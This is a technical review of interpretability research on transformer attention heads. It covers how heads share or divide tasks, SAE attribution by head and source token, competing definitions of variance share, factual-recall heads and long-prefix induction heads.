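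Counting the available numbers explains why. When the score scales are small, each task needs its own set of input strengths. Because the output scales have to cancel, $H$ heads can provide only $H-1$ independent sets. With two heads, both tasks must share one set, but three heads provide enough sets to do both without interference. By the same count, $N$ tasks would need $N+1$ heads, and errors would be unavoidable only with fewer heads than that. Giving each task its own pair of heads would be easier to interpret but would take $2N$ heads.

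Including an irrelevant input also did little harm in this experiment, because over 40 examples such an input has almost no correlation with the response and mostly adds a little noise. The two-head model accordingly gave the shared inputs a score scale of about 0.13 and the others about 0.12. He, Pan and colleagues tested the sharing only with three heads and two tasks, and the learned pattern varied between runs.

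### Several hidden processes at once

The examples in a regression prompt can come in any order, but in most sequences it matters how far back a token is. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studies a family of sequences for which one can calculate how much attention a token at each distance should get. In these sequences, a hidden state with three possible values changes at random and emits one of three tokens at each step. To predict the next token, the model needs a probability for each value of the hidden state given the tokens so far, which is called a belief.

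The exact method updates the belief one token at a time, starting each update from the previous belief. An attention layer handles all earlier tokens in parallel, and in a one-layer model what a head moves from a source token depends only on that token and its position. At best, the model can start from the long-run probabilities and add a separate correction for each earlier token. If the hidden state moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$, a token's correction is multiplied by $1-3x$ with every step. At $x=0.15$ this factor is 0.55, so tokens one, two and three steps further back than a given token should get 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17 times as much attention as it does. The trained model's attention closely followed this decay and hardly depended on which tokens were present.

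If $x$ is above one third, the factor is negative. At $x=0.5$, the hidden state changes at every step. A token that suggests state 1 is then evidence against state 1 one step later and weaker evidence for it two steps later, so the corrections are −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on. One head cannot produce these alternating signs with positive attention weights, but two can. For example, one head could attend to tokens an even number of steps back, while the other attends to tokens an odd number of steps back and writes the correction with its sign reversed. Piotrowski and colleagues likewise assign the positive and negative parts to two heads in their theory. Two heads are needed for the same reason as in regression, although here their attention patterns would be visibly different.

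A sequence can also come from several such hidden processes running in parallel, with each token carrying information about all of them. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that transformers trained on these sequences keep a separate belief for each process. The beliefs lie in perpendicular subspaces of the residual stream, so a layer can update one without changing the others. This held even for a chain of five processes in which each depended on those above it.

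*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) found that each process need not have its own heads, even though the beliefs are separate. The task determines only the total that the heads add to each subspace, so the heads can produce that total in many different ways.

Suppose there are two processes, A and B, and two earlier tokens. The update for A needs the newer token at strength 0.6 and the older one at 0.4, while the update for B needs the newer token at 0.2 and the older one at 0.8. Both arrangements below provide exactly these strengths.

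| Arrangement | Head | Attention to newer token | Attention to older token | Strength written to A | Strength written to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Separate | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Shared | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In the separate arrangement, each head updates one process, while in the shared arrangement, each head reads one token and updates both. The layer's output is identical, so the training loss does not favor either arrangement. The shared heads arguably have clear roles too, since each reads a single position. With more heads and less tidy numbers, though, the individual patterns could be hard to interpret even when the totals are exact.

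To recover the totals, the study introduces effective subspace attention, a scalar that combines the attention patterns with what the OV circuits write into a subspace. In the example, a calculation of this kind multiplies each head's attention weight $A^h(t,s)$ by $c^h_A$, the strength with which the head writes to A, and adds up the heads:

$$E_A(t,s)=\sum_h c^h_A\,A^h(t,s)$$

For the newer token, the separate arrangement gives 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the shared one gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Both give 0.4 for the older token. Unlike an attention pattern, the result can be negative, so it can represent the alternating corrections. This simple version assumes that the heads write the same content to A, differing only in strength and sign. Otherwise, a single number per pair of tokens would not fully describe the update.

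The study found three divisions of labour. Heads may specialise in one process, several heads may combine to update one process, or one head may contribute to several. The division depends on the number of heads, the course of training and the generator's spectrum, which describes how quickly, and with what sign, the influence of past tokens fades. Piotrowski and colleagues' results suggest how the spectrum affects this division. Two processes that fade at the same rate need the same attention pattern, so one head could serve both without loss. Processes that fade at different rates favour specialisation if there are enough heads. A process with a negative factor needs at least two heads.

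This resembles the case that Luger and colleagues looked for in real language models, in which a behaviour is hard to interpret in any one head but clear in the sum. If separate and shared heads give the same loss, training may produce sharing even when the layer has heads to spare. A feature spread over several heads is then not evidence that the model had too few, though it is commonly taken as such. The method also requires knowing the subspaces. In these models the theory predicts what they should contain, but in a language model researchers would first have to find them, for instance with an SAE, and the result would depend on finding the right ones.

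Training does sometimes give heads different roles. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) describes a model trained to multiply the elements of a monoid, a set whose multiplication cannot always be undone. Two elements belong to the same class if multiplication can turn each into the other. One head's attention varied mainly with the class, and its OV circuit appeared to project the elements into the subspace where the answer should lie. The other three heads had finer patterns, consistent with telling apart elements of the same class. The individual patterns therefore show a rough division between coarse and fine information, but they alone do not establish how the three finer heads differ from each other.

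### Several heads with the same job

The heads in a layer may also all do the same thing. In *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to count and asked whether the heads all solve the same subtask or solve different ones that work only in combination. They found that, as far as the meaning of the task is concerned, the heads behave like a pseudo-ensemble, solving the same subtask much as the separate models in an ensemble solve the same problem and pool their answers. But the model has to weight the heads' outputs unequally when it combines them.

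An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the right count is 3 and two heads both write 3 along the direction that represents the count, so either head alone is enough to read it off. Head 1 also writes 1 along an unwanted direction, and head 2 writes −2 along it. An equal average gives the right count but leaves −0.5 along the unwanted direction. Taking two thirds of head 1 and one third of head 2 still gives 3, and this 2:1 ratio is the only one that removes the unwanted part completely.

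Heads like these are redundant in that a researcher could train a small classifier to read the count from either one, which would make them look like copies. But if the researcher removed one head and left the other unchanged, later computation might still suffer because the two would no longer balance each other. Zsámboki and colleagues' result is therefore a reason not to treat agreement about the answer as proof that heads are interchangeable.

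The two-layer model in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* has eight second-layer heads that also seem to share a function. Each sequence shows two handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a third character for the model to label. The correct label is always one of the two shown. By the end of training, the model has memorised which label belongs to which class of character, but it uses this knowledge only to choose between the two labels in the sequence. The second-layer heads attend from the last character to the correct label and copy it, even when the researchers pair that label with the wrong character.

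The eight heads have similar attention patterns on average but differ on individual sequences. They also don't attend fully to the right label. An average weight below 1 can result from two different situations, as in these invented attention weights on the right label, where the wrong label gets the rest.

| Sequence | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Second | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
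| Third | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Fourth | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Both heads average 0.8, and each alone would choose the wrong label once in four sequences. Their sum is always above 1, so together they always choose the right label. If head 2 had the same weights as head 1, the averages would be unchanged, but both heads would make the same mistake, so having both would not help.

The researchers also tested what each head does with the label it attends to. They fixed how a head divided its attention between the right label and the wrong one, and passed only that head's output to the rest of the model. Over 5,000 sequences, accuracy tracked the attention on the right label almost perfectly, so every second-layer head can copy labels by itself. If any part of the task is spread over the heads, it is matching labels to characters, which determines where the heads attend.

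In the follow-up that they call preliminary, the researchers isolated a head and varied the temperature of its softmax, which makes its attention sharper or flatter. This can help to distinguish a head that favours the right label too weakly from one that favours the wrong label. Sharpening moves attention towards whichever label already has more, so it increases the weight on the right label in the first case and on the wrong label in the second.

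They also report that the heads interact non-additively. That finding would be less informative if it were measured by accuracy. In the table, where guessing gives 50 per cent, each head alone gets 75 per cent and the two together get 100, so their gains add up exactly even though each corrects the other's mistake. Two identical heads would get 75 per cent both alone and together, which is not additive even though they are copies. Comparing which sequences each head gets wrong would give better evidence of a division of labour.

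The same model shows that a head's function can change even when its weights barely change. Earlier in training, the second-layer heads were induction heads, which found the label by matching the last character to its earlier example. Later the model switched to using its memorised labels. Putting the final second-layer weights into earlier versions of the model barely changed their behaviour, except in versions from the very start of training. The change was in the first layer, whose heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own token instead. The second layer still depended on the first at the end of training. Cutting the first layer's effect on the second layer's keys reduced accuracy from 98.7 to 57.5 per cent, close to guessing. The weights of the second-layer heads alone would therefore not reveal which of the two strategies the model was using.

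## Splitting a feature's activation by head and by source token

In the small models of the last two sections, researchers knew from the task which units to look for. They don't know this in advance for a language model trained on ordinary text, so they take the features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds and trace each one back to the heads and source tokens that produced it. Kissane and colleagues developed this method for attention layers along with their SAEs.

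### Two ways to divide a feature among heads

Each head computes a weighted average $z_h$ of value vectors, which are the source tokens' residual vectors multiplied by the head's value weights. The SAEs of Kissane and colleagues take as input the $z_h$ of all the heads in a layer, concatenated before the output weights add the heads together.

Every dictionary entry has an encoder direction $w$ and a decoder direction $d$, and each consists of one slice per head. Weight-based attribution uses the decoder. A head's share of the feature is the length of its slice divided by the sum of all the slices' lengths:

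$$\text{share}_h=\frac{\lVert d_h\rVert}{\sum_k\lVert d_k\rVert}$$

This calculation requires no text, so a researcher can quickly run it for a whole dictionary. Kissane and colleagues tried it on GELU-2L, a small two-layer language model with an induction head called 1.6 (layer 1, head 6, counting from zero). They selected 586 features for which this head had a share of at least 60 per cent. They then tested each feature for induction behaviour, meaning that it stays off the first time a pair of tokens occurs and activates on the first token of the pair when it occurs again. Of the 586 features, 450 passed, compared with 3 of 500 features for which the head's share was below 10 per cent. In GPT-2 Small, heads that earlier work had linked to particular tasks also had large shares in features for those tasks. For example, head 9.1 had a large share in features that continue a numbered sequence,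 and heads 9.9 and 9.6 had the largest shares in features that predict a name from the context.

The shares are still a rough measure. A length cannot be negative, so a head that works against the others counts as much as one that helps them. Many small slices can also add up to a large total. If one of twelve heads has a slice of length 0.9 and the other eleven have slices of 0.13, the first head's share is 39 per cent, although it accounts for 81 per cent of the squared length. Finally, the scale of $z_h$ is arbitrary. Doubling a head's value weights and halving its output weights leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but doubles $z_h$, so the SAE's slice must be longer to reconstruct it. Multiplying each slice by the head's output weights before measuring its length would avoid this problem.

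Activation-based attribution, which Kissane and colleagues call direct feature attribution, uses the encoder. Leaving out the bias and the threshold, the feature's activation at destination token $t$ is

$$f(t)=\sum_h w_h\cdot z_h(t)$$

Head $h$ contributes $w_h\cdot z_h(t)$, which varies from token to token and can be negative. The two methods disagreed about one feature in GELU-2L, for which a head was important by activation but not by decoder weights. The researchers could not fully explain this. Perhaps the encoder relies on that head's output because it tends to accompany the feature, while the decoder assigns most of the feature's content to other heads.

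A head's share of the summed contributions can greatly understate its effect on the activation, because the share omits the encoder's bias. Suppose three heads contribute 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1, as in the first section's "Which" example, and the bias is −1.5. The contributions sum to 2.2, so the activation is 0.7. Without the second head, which supplies 41 per cent of the sum, the total falls to 1.3. This is less than the 1.5 needed to offset the bias, so the feature turns off completely.

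### Crossing heads with source tokens

Each head's contribution splits further by source token because $z_h(t)$ is a weighted average of value vectors, as in the first section's formula. If $v^h_s$ is head $h$'s value vector for source token $s$, the head's contribution from that token is $A^h(t,s)\,(w_h\cdot v^h_s)$. These terms fill a table with a row for each head and a column for each source token. The invented example below is for one destination token in a text that contains "Which" twice.

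| | Earlier "Which" | Later "Which" | Other tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Head 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Head 3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

The row totals are the attribution by head, and the column totals are the attribution by source token. The totals show that three heads contribute and that 92 per cent of the activation comes from "Which". They don't show that head 3 gets most of its contribution from other tokens, so a reader who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that all three heads move information from "Which". They also don't show that head 1 depends almost entirely on the later "Which", while head 2 uses both occurrences equally.

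Each table describes one destination token, so a researcher has to combine tables from many texts to find out what a head usually does. The columns must then mean the same thing in every table. The fourteenth token is usually a different word in each text, so it makes sense to group source tokens by a property such as the word itself or the offset from the destination token. This choice determines which differences between heads the combined table can show.

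### "Which", "board" and "pets"

Kissane and colleagues examined three features from the second layer of GELU-2L in detail, measuring contributions over 10 million tokens. One feature is active inside questions that start with "Which". Its strong activations fell almost entirely within the first ten tokens after a "Which" and before any punctuation, while its weak activations were more mixed. The feature directly raises the logits of question marks, which helps the model end the question.

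Three heads each account for more than 10 per cent of the variance of this feature's contributions. "Which" tokens account for more than half of the variance across source tokens over all activations, and for more than 95 per cent where the activation is above 2. Examined individually, each of the three heads mainly moves information from "Which".

The increase from 50 to 95 per cent may partly come from how the tokens were selected. Choosing tokens with a high sum favours whatever source tends to make large contributions, so its share would probably rise anyway. Weak activations may also contain interference from other features. But large activations affect the model's predictions most, and for those the description "moves 'Which'" is accurate.

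The "board" feature performs induction. If "blackboard" occurred earlier and the text reaches "black" again, the feature activates and raises the logit of "board". Head 1.6 accounts for 94 per cent of the feature's variance, and for activations above 5, "board" tokens account for over 99.9 per cent of the variance across source tokens. Kissane and colleagues wrote a sentence about fingernails on a "chalk", where the model confidently predicts "board" even though "board" had not appeared earlier in the text. The feature stayed off until they added an earlier "chalkboard". Ablating the feature increased the model's loss, and 82 per cent of the increase was on tokens where "board" was the right continuation.

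The "pets" feature stays active through most of a text about pets. Kissane and colleagues argue that a single head can easily produce a feature like this by attending to earlier words such as "dog" and "veterinary". They found that the head contributing most attends to these words, which account for over 90 per cent of the variance at activations above 2. They do not give the head's share of the whole feature.

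A single head could presumably attend back to "Which" as easily as to "dog". The "Which" feature does not require combining two pieces of information, unlike Greenspan and Wynroe's toy task with its pairs of signal tokens, so the need to detect "Which" does not by itself explain why GELU-2L uses three heads. The study does not establish whether the heads are copies, cover different ranges, or preserve the feature when one of them attends elsewhere. Kissane and colleagues did not measure over many texts whether the heads attend more to different occurrences of "Which" or respond under different conditions. They also did not remove the three heads separately and together, or compare what else the heads write. They reasonably present the feature as a sign that SAEs could help with the hypothesised problem of attention superposition, but they do not show that the feature is an example of it.

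### What a percentage of variance means

For these features, the researchers calculated a head's "fraction of variance" by squaring its contributions, adding the squares over all tokens and dividing by the same sum for all heads. If $c_h(t)$ is head $h$'s contribution at token $t$, the formula is

$$\text{share}_h=\frac{\sum_t c_h(t)^2}{\sum_k\sum_t c_k(t)^2}$$

These shares always add up to 100 per cent, but they are not shares of the variance of the feature itself. That variance also depends on how the heads vary together. For two heads,

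$$\text{Var}(c_1+c_2)=\text{Var}(c_1)+\text{Var}(c_2)+2\,\text{Cov}(c_1,c_2)$$

If the two heads make identical contributions, each with a variance of 1, the total has a variance of 4. Each head's own variance is 25 per cent of that, and the covariance term is the other half. Splitting the covariance term equally raises each head's share to 50 per cent. Either head also predicts the total perfectly, since the total is always twice its contribution. Each head therefore explains 25, 50 or 100 per cent of the feature, depending on the definition.

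The table compares four definitions for two heads whose contributions average zero. The heads have equal variance in the first two cases. In the last case, head 2 always contributes −0.5 times what head 1 does. Each cell gives the percentages for heads 1 and 2.

| Definition | Identical heads | Unrelated heads | Head 2 cancels half of head 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own squares over all heads' squares | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 80 and 20 |
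| Own variance over the total's variance | 25 and 25 | 50 and 50 | 400 and 100 |
| Covariance with the total over the total's variance | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 200 and −100 |
| Squared correlation with the total | 100 and 100 | 50 and 50 | 100 and 100 |

The definition used for the "Which" feature gives the same shares whether the heads are copies of each other or unrelated, so three heads each having a share above 10 per cent is not evidence for or against redundancy. The squared correlation distinguishes these cases, but it gives a perfect score to a head that only cancels other heads' contributions. Under the covariance definition, the shares always add up to 100 per cent and show which heads oppose the total, but they don't distinguish copies from unrelated heads either.

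It would help to report the correlation between the heads' contributions next to any percentage. In the three cases it is 1, 0 and −1. The correlation also depends on which tokens are included. Suppose 1 per cent of tokens are in "Which" questions and two heads contribute nothing elsewhere. Inside the questions, each contributes either 0.5 or 1.5, independently of the other. Their correlation is then zero inside the questions but about 0.8 over all tokens, because both are zero at the same times. The high figure reflects that both heads detect the questions, even though their contributions vary separately within them.

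Using squares instead of variances also gives heads credit for constant contributions. If one head contributes 1 at every token and another contributes 2 at every fourth token and 0 elsewhere, each accounts for 50 per cent of the sum of squares, even though only the second helps to distinguish one token from another.

### What frozen attention patterns leave out

Splitting a feature by source token treats the attention weights as fixed, so it does not show why a head attends to a token. For the "board" feature, the attribution assigns nearly all of the activation to "board" tokens, but head 1.6 attends to the right token because of the word before it. When the text reaches "black" again, the head attends to a token that followed an earlier "black". It can do this because a head in the first layer has copied information about each token to the next position. The attribution would be the same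 if head 1.6 simply attended to every "board".

The attribution gives the earlier "black" almost no credit, but replacing it with "white" would turn the feature off, because the head would no longer have a match. A small contribution is therefore not evidence that a token is unimportant.

Kissane and colleagues also apply the attribution recursively, splitting the source token's residual vector into contributions from earlier attention heads and SAE features, then splitting those contributions in turn. This can trace information through several layers, but it freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation at every step. Their tool cannot pass through MLP layers because they are not linear. They acknowledge that they leave the QK circuits unexplained.

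A gradient recovers part of what is missing. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, studied CLIP, a family of models that relate images to text, and asked how a head's contribution to a feature would respond to a small change in attention. Let $A_s$ be the attention weight on source token $s$, let $g_s$ be the reading of its value vector along the feature, and let $b=\sum_s A_s g_s$ be the head's contribution. The derivative of $b$ with respect to the token's attention score before the softmax is

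$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial\,\text{score}_s}=A_s\,(g_s-b)$$

For example, a head might divide its attention equally between two tokens with readings of 1 and 3. The tokens contribute 0.5 and 1.5, so $b$ is 2. The derivatives are −0.5 and 0.5. The first token contributes positively, but attending to it more would weaken the feature, because that attention would come from a token with a higher reading. The derivative accounts for this competition between tokens, but it only holds for small changes and doesn't show how the attention scores arose.

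Researchers need the query and key weights to see how a feature affects where a head attends. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes a way to pass an SAE feature's decoder direction through these weights for each head in the next layer. The query result indicates how the feature changes what a position attends to, and the key result indicates how it changes the attention that position receives. A feature may have a precise effect on attention without corresponding to any recognisable word. Because the method uses only weights, it shows how a feature could affect a head's attention but not whether it caused the attention in a particular text.

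### Facts recalled by adding many heads

The same split works for a model's predictions, because a word's logit is also approximately a reading along one direction. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda applied it to 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", mostly with Pythia-2.8B, an open language model. They split each head's effect on the answer into a part from the subject ("Michael Jordan") and a part from the relation ("plays the sport of"). The heads are in different layers, so these parts are summed across the model rather than within one layer's output.

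The researchers defined subject heads as those that get over ten times as much of their effect from the subject as from the relation. Relation heads have the opposite ratio, and mixed heads fall in between. Subject heads raise words associated with Jordan, and some of them raise "basketball" even when the prompt asks for his country. Relation heads raise many sports, whoever the player is. Both kinds of head raise "basketball", so it can be the model's top answer even if it isn't the top answer of either kind alone.

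Mixed heads show why the split is useful. In one head in Pythia's layer 22, the relation contributes slightly more to "games" (1.08) than to "basketball" (1.03). The subject adds 0.40 to "basketball" and less to "games", which brings the totals to 1.43 for "basketball" and 1.35 for "games". The totals alone would show that the head prefers "basketball", but not that this preference depends on the subject.

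Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18 per cent of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24 per cent, mixed heads 27 per cent and MLP layers 30 per cent. The researchers measured the logit relative to the average word. They left out several components that lowered it, so these percentages are shares of the support for the answer only.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda call the general pattern additive. Their definition requires several components that each independently raise the correct answer's score and have meaningfully different outputs. The second condition deliberately excludes a model that becomes more confident by adding two identical components. Their example is a model that recognises multiples of 6. One circuit adds 1 for multiples of 2, another adds 1 for multiples of 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The result is 0.5 for 12 but −0.5 for 8 or 9. Only the sum identifies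 multiples of 6, but each circuit's role is understandable by itself.

The project began as a search for attention superposition. Models probably know more kinds of facts than they have heads, so they might use different combinations of heads for different relations. If so, the relation would have to affect which heads read from the subject. The researchers found only a handful of subject heads whose attention clearly depended on the relation, all connected with countries, and concluded that the theory did not fit the evidence.

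*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) reports a result closer to the original idea, for facts that depend on a year. Changing the relation changed which heads read from the subject. Ablating what the most relation-sensitive heads read there often changed the model's top answer. The researchers used random heads with contributions of similar size as a comparison and concluded that the sensitive heads have a causal role. This shows that the relation can affect how the work is divided between heads, but not that the model is short of heads or that their individual roles are unclear.

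The information a head reads from a source token may also have come from an earlier token. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, one head raised "basketball" for Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation. When Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda stopped the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, the head raised much the same sports for every player. Information about the player had therefore moved to the relation's tokens before the head read it. In longer texts, where information can pass through many tokens, the columns of a head-by-source table could be quite misleading about where it began.

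Heads can use the same source token for opposite purposes. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes prompts containing a false answer that competes with the true one the model learned in training. For example, a prompt might contain the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, followed by a question about where it is. Several heads strongly supported the false answer and two supported the true one, but all of them attended mainly to the false answer. A head can support one answer by suppressing another that it attends to. Kissane and colleagues found suppression features of this kind in GPT-2 Small that lower the logit of a word that already occurred in the context.

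Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, tested whether the heads' separate contributions contain information that their sum obscures. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to identify the relation between two entities from a model's activations just before it names the second entity. With five possible relations and five training examples of each, probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were right 91.1 per cent of the time when given each head's contribution separately, and 86.8 per cent when given the unsplit activations. Probes given only what each head read from the first entity were right 64.6 per cent of the time, which means much of the useful information came from other tokens.

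Separate contributions may have the advantage because adding heads together hides differences that a classifier could use. The advantage may also come from having many more numbers to choose from, since Popovič and Färber selected the 3,000 most informative numbers for each relation. They then split the probe's decisions by head and source token. As they point out, this explains the probe's decisions and not how the language model works. A probe may rely on a difference between heads that no later layer uses.

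### One dictionary for the layer or one for each head

Liu and colleagues train a separate encoder for each head, followed by a shared decoder that predicts the layer's output, because they expect a single encoder given all the heads' outputs to mix unrelated concepts. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) also decomposes each head's output separately. With this approach, the "Which" feature could appear as three features, one for each head, and a researcher would have to notice that they belong together.

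The choice affects how often features seem to span several heads. Suppose that three heads each produce a signal of strength 1 at once. Three separate dictionary entries have a total activation of 3, while a single entry with a slice for each head and a direction of length 1 needs an activation of only $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7. If training penalises the sum of activations, as is common, it favours the single entry. It may do so even when the heads differ slightly, as long as separate entries would improve reconstruction only a little. A layer-wide SAE can therefore merge heads that have related but distinct roles.

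Liu and colleagues cite the weight-based attribution of Kissane and colleagues as evidence that heads work independently. This is doubtful, because one can calculate a share for every head whether or not the heads work independently, and three heads contribute substantially to the "Which" feature. Liu and colleagues' own intervention is better evidence. CLIP can classify a picture by the writing in it instead of the object, for example labelling a cat with "Goose" written across it as a goose. They identified heads whose features mostly respond to writing and moved these heads' attention away from the image. This improved classification of such pictures by up to 46.9 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about 1 per cent. Some heads in these models evidently have roles distinct enough that changing them has little effect on other abilities. But the researchers selected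 only the most extreme heads and left intermediate ones unclassified, so the result does not show that most heads are like this.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) gives less support for treating heads as units. In a vision transformer with twelve heads per layer, the researchers added up the contributions within each head and measured how concentrated the totals were using Hoyer sparsity, which is 0 if all heads contribute equally and 1 if a single head contributes everything. Contributions were only slightly more concentrated across real heads than across random groups of the same activation dimensions, and the difference was well within the variation across the dataset. The researchers concluded that the heads are minimally specialised.

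That conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports, because sparsity measures how concentrated the contributions are, not how specialised the heads are. Twelve heads that contribute equally have a sparsity of 0 whether they are copies of one another or all have different functions.

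## Comparing how far back, how widely and on what condition heads attend

Heads that contribute equally to a feature may differ in where they attend. Two heads that both move information from "Which" might favour occurrences at different distances, or spread their attention over different numbers of occurrences. One might also attend to "Which" only on some condition, such as no full stop having appeared since.

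### Distance and breadth

A head's attention at offset $\delta$ is $A^h(t,t-\delta)$, its weight on the token $\delta$ positions before the destination. Two numbers summarise these weights for one destination token:

$$\text{mean offset}=\sum_\delta \delta\,A^h(t,t-\delta)$$

$$\text{breadth}=\exp\Big(-\sum_\delta A^h(t,t-\delta)\,\ln A^h(t,t-\delta)\Big)$$

The expression inside the exponential is the entropy of the weights, which rises as the head spreads its attention more evenly. The exponential converts the entropy into a number of tokens, so a head that attends equally to $n$ tokens has a breadth of $n$. The table compares two invented heads that attend only to the last four tokens.

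| | Offset 1 | Offset 2 | Offset 3 | Offset 4 | Mean offset | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Head 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Both measures depend on the text as well as on the head, because the softmax makes the attention weights over all source tokens sum to 1. Suppose head 1 also attends to newlines, and a newline ten tokens back gets half of its attention. This halves the other four weights, raises the mean offset from 1.6 to 5.8, and raises the breadth from 2.6 to 3.2, even though the head's scores for the four nearer tokens haven't changed.

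The ratio between two softmax weights depends only on the difference between their scores, so the newline doesn't change the ratios among the other four weights. A researcher can take one type of source token, divide the weights on those tokens by their sum, and calculate both measures from the result. With the newline excluded, head 1 again gets 1.6 and 2.6. The sum is also worth reporting because it shows how much attention that type receives in total.

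In the first section's example with two occurrences of "Which", head 1 put 0.5 of its attention on the nearer one and 0.1 on the farther, while head 2 put 0.15 on each. If the occurrences are 3 and 9 tokens back, head 1 has a mean offset of 4 and a breadth of 1.6 over "Which" tokens, and head 2 has a mean offset of 6 and a breadth of 2. In a text with only one "Which", both heads would have a breadth of 1 and the same mean offset, whatever their preferences. It is therefore important to compare heads on the same destination tokens and to separate the results by distance. For source tokens of type $c$, one can calculate

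$$\bar A^h_c(\delta)=\text{average of }A^h(t,t-\delta)\text{ over all }t\text{ with a token of type }c\text{ at offset }\delta$$

This distinguishes a head that seldom attends far back from a head that seldom has a suitable token there.

The order of averaging also affects the measured breadth. A head might put all its attention on offset 1 at half of the destination tokens and on offset 4 at the other half. Its breadth is 1 at every token, but averaging the weights first would give a breadth of 2. The mean offset would be 2.5, although the head never attends two or three tokens back.

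Luger and colleagues point out that researchers have done less work on heads that often attend far back. They suggest studying such heads in long transcripts, for example to learn how a system prompt guides a model throughout a conversation.

### Two induction heads that looked redundant

Offset and breadth may not distinguish heads that attend to the same token and differ only in when they attend to it. An example is induction heads 5.1 and 5.5 of GPT-2 Small, which seem to do the same job.

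Kissane and colleagues looked for a difference by inspecting the ten SAE features with the largest weight-based shares for each head. The features for head 5.1 tended to be active only when at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage. If a text contains "green tea leaves" and later reaches "green tea", two words match, so predicting "leaves" is long-prefix induction. If it later reaches "black tea" instead, only "tea" matches. The features suggested that head 5.1 specialises in long-prefix induction, while head 5.5 mostly handles cases where only one token matches.

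They then tested this hypothesis without SAEs, using sequences of random tokens with repeated passages of different lengths. They measured each head's induction score, which is its average attention to the token that induction would predict next. With one matching token, head 5.5 scored about 0.7 and head 5.1 scored below 0.3. Head 5.1 scored above 0.7 with longer matches.

For the second test, they found real cases of long-prefix induction in text like GPT-2's training data and replaced the second matching token to the left with a random one, so that only one token still matched. In the example, this would turn one "green" into an unrelated word. Head 5.1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still averaged 0.43.

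These tests are convincing because they change the condition directly without moving the token to be copied. A different test could easily have missed the distinction. Researchers often find induction heads by giving the model a random string followed by an exact copy. If the string has 50 tokens, the match is at least two tokens long at 49 of the 50 positions in the copy. Both heads would score highly at nearly all of these positions and look like duplicates.

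The two heads together may provide something that neither provides alone. On the random sequences, their scores add up to less than about 1 after a one-token match and to more than 1.4 after a longer one. If both heads copy the tokens they attend to, the layer supports the predicted token more strongly when there is better evidence that a passage is repeating. We can't tell from attention scores whether later layers use this difference.

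Induction heads do not always differ in this way. Kissane and colleagues note that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had earlier found long-prefix behaviour in both induction heads of a two-layer model.

Heads can also differ in what counts as a match. In Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues found that induction heads in early layers often match exact tokens, while those in middle layers match more loosely, for example across languages or between family relationships such as "aunt" and "uncle". One such head attends from "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the newline after "dream", because the words share a vowel sound, and copies the newline as an ordinary induction head would. The induction score would miss this match because it counts only exact ones.

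### Which features produce an attention score

Researchers found the condition for head 5.1 by forming a guess and testing it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct method, QK attribution, which splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the destination token and one at the source token.

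The method starts with SAEs trained on the residual stream. These describe the vector at the destination token as a sum of feature directions $u_i$ with activations $a_i$, and the vector at the source token as a sum of directions $u_j$ with activations $b_j$. The score before the softmax is then

$$x_t^\top W_{QK}^h\,x_s=\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\,\big(u_i^\top W_{QK}^h\,u_j\big)$$

plus terms for the SAE's bias and for whatever it fails to reconstruct. With those terms included, the contributions add up exactly to the score.

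In one example, a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later reaches "Aunt Mary", where Claude Haiku 3.5 predicts "Sue". Two pairs of features independently contribute to the attention from the second "Mary" to "Sue". One pair links a feature for "Mary" to a feature for the token after "Mary", and the other links two features for the names of aunts and uncles. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt, contribute little.

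The table shows how this could distinguish two heads that give "Sue" the same score. The numbers are invented.

| Feature at the second "Mary" | Feature at "Sue" | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | Token after "Mary" | 5 | 1 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | Name of an aunt or uncle | 1 | 5 |
| Total score | | 6 | 6 |

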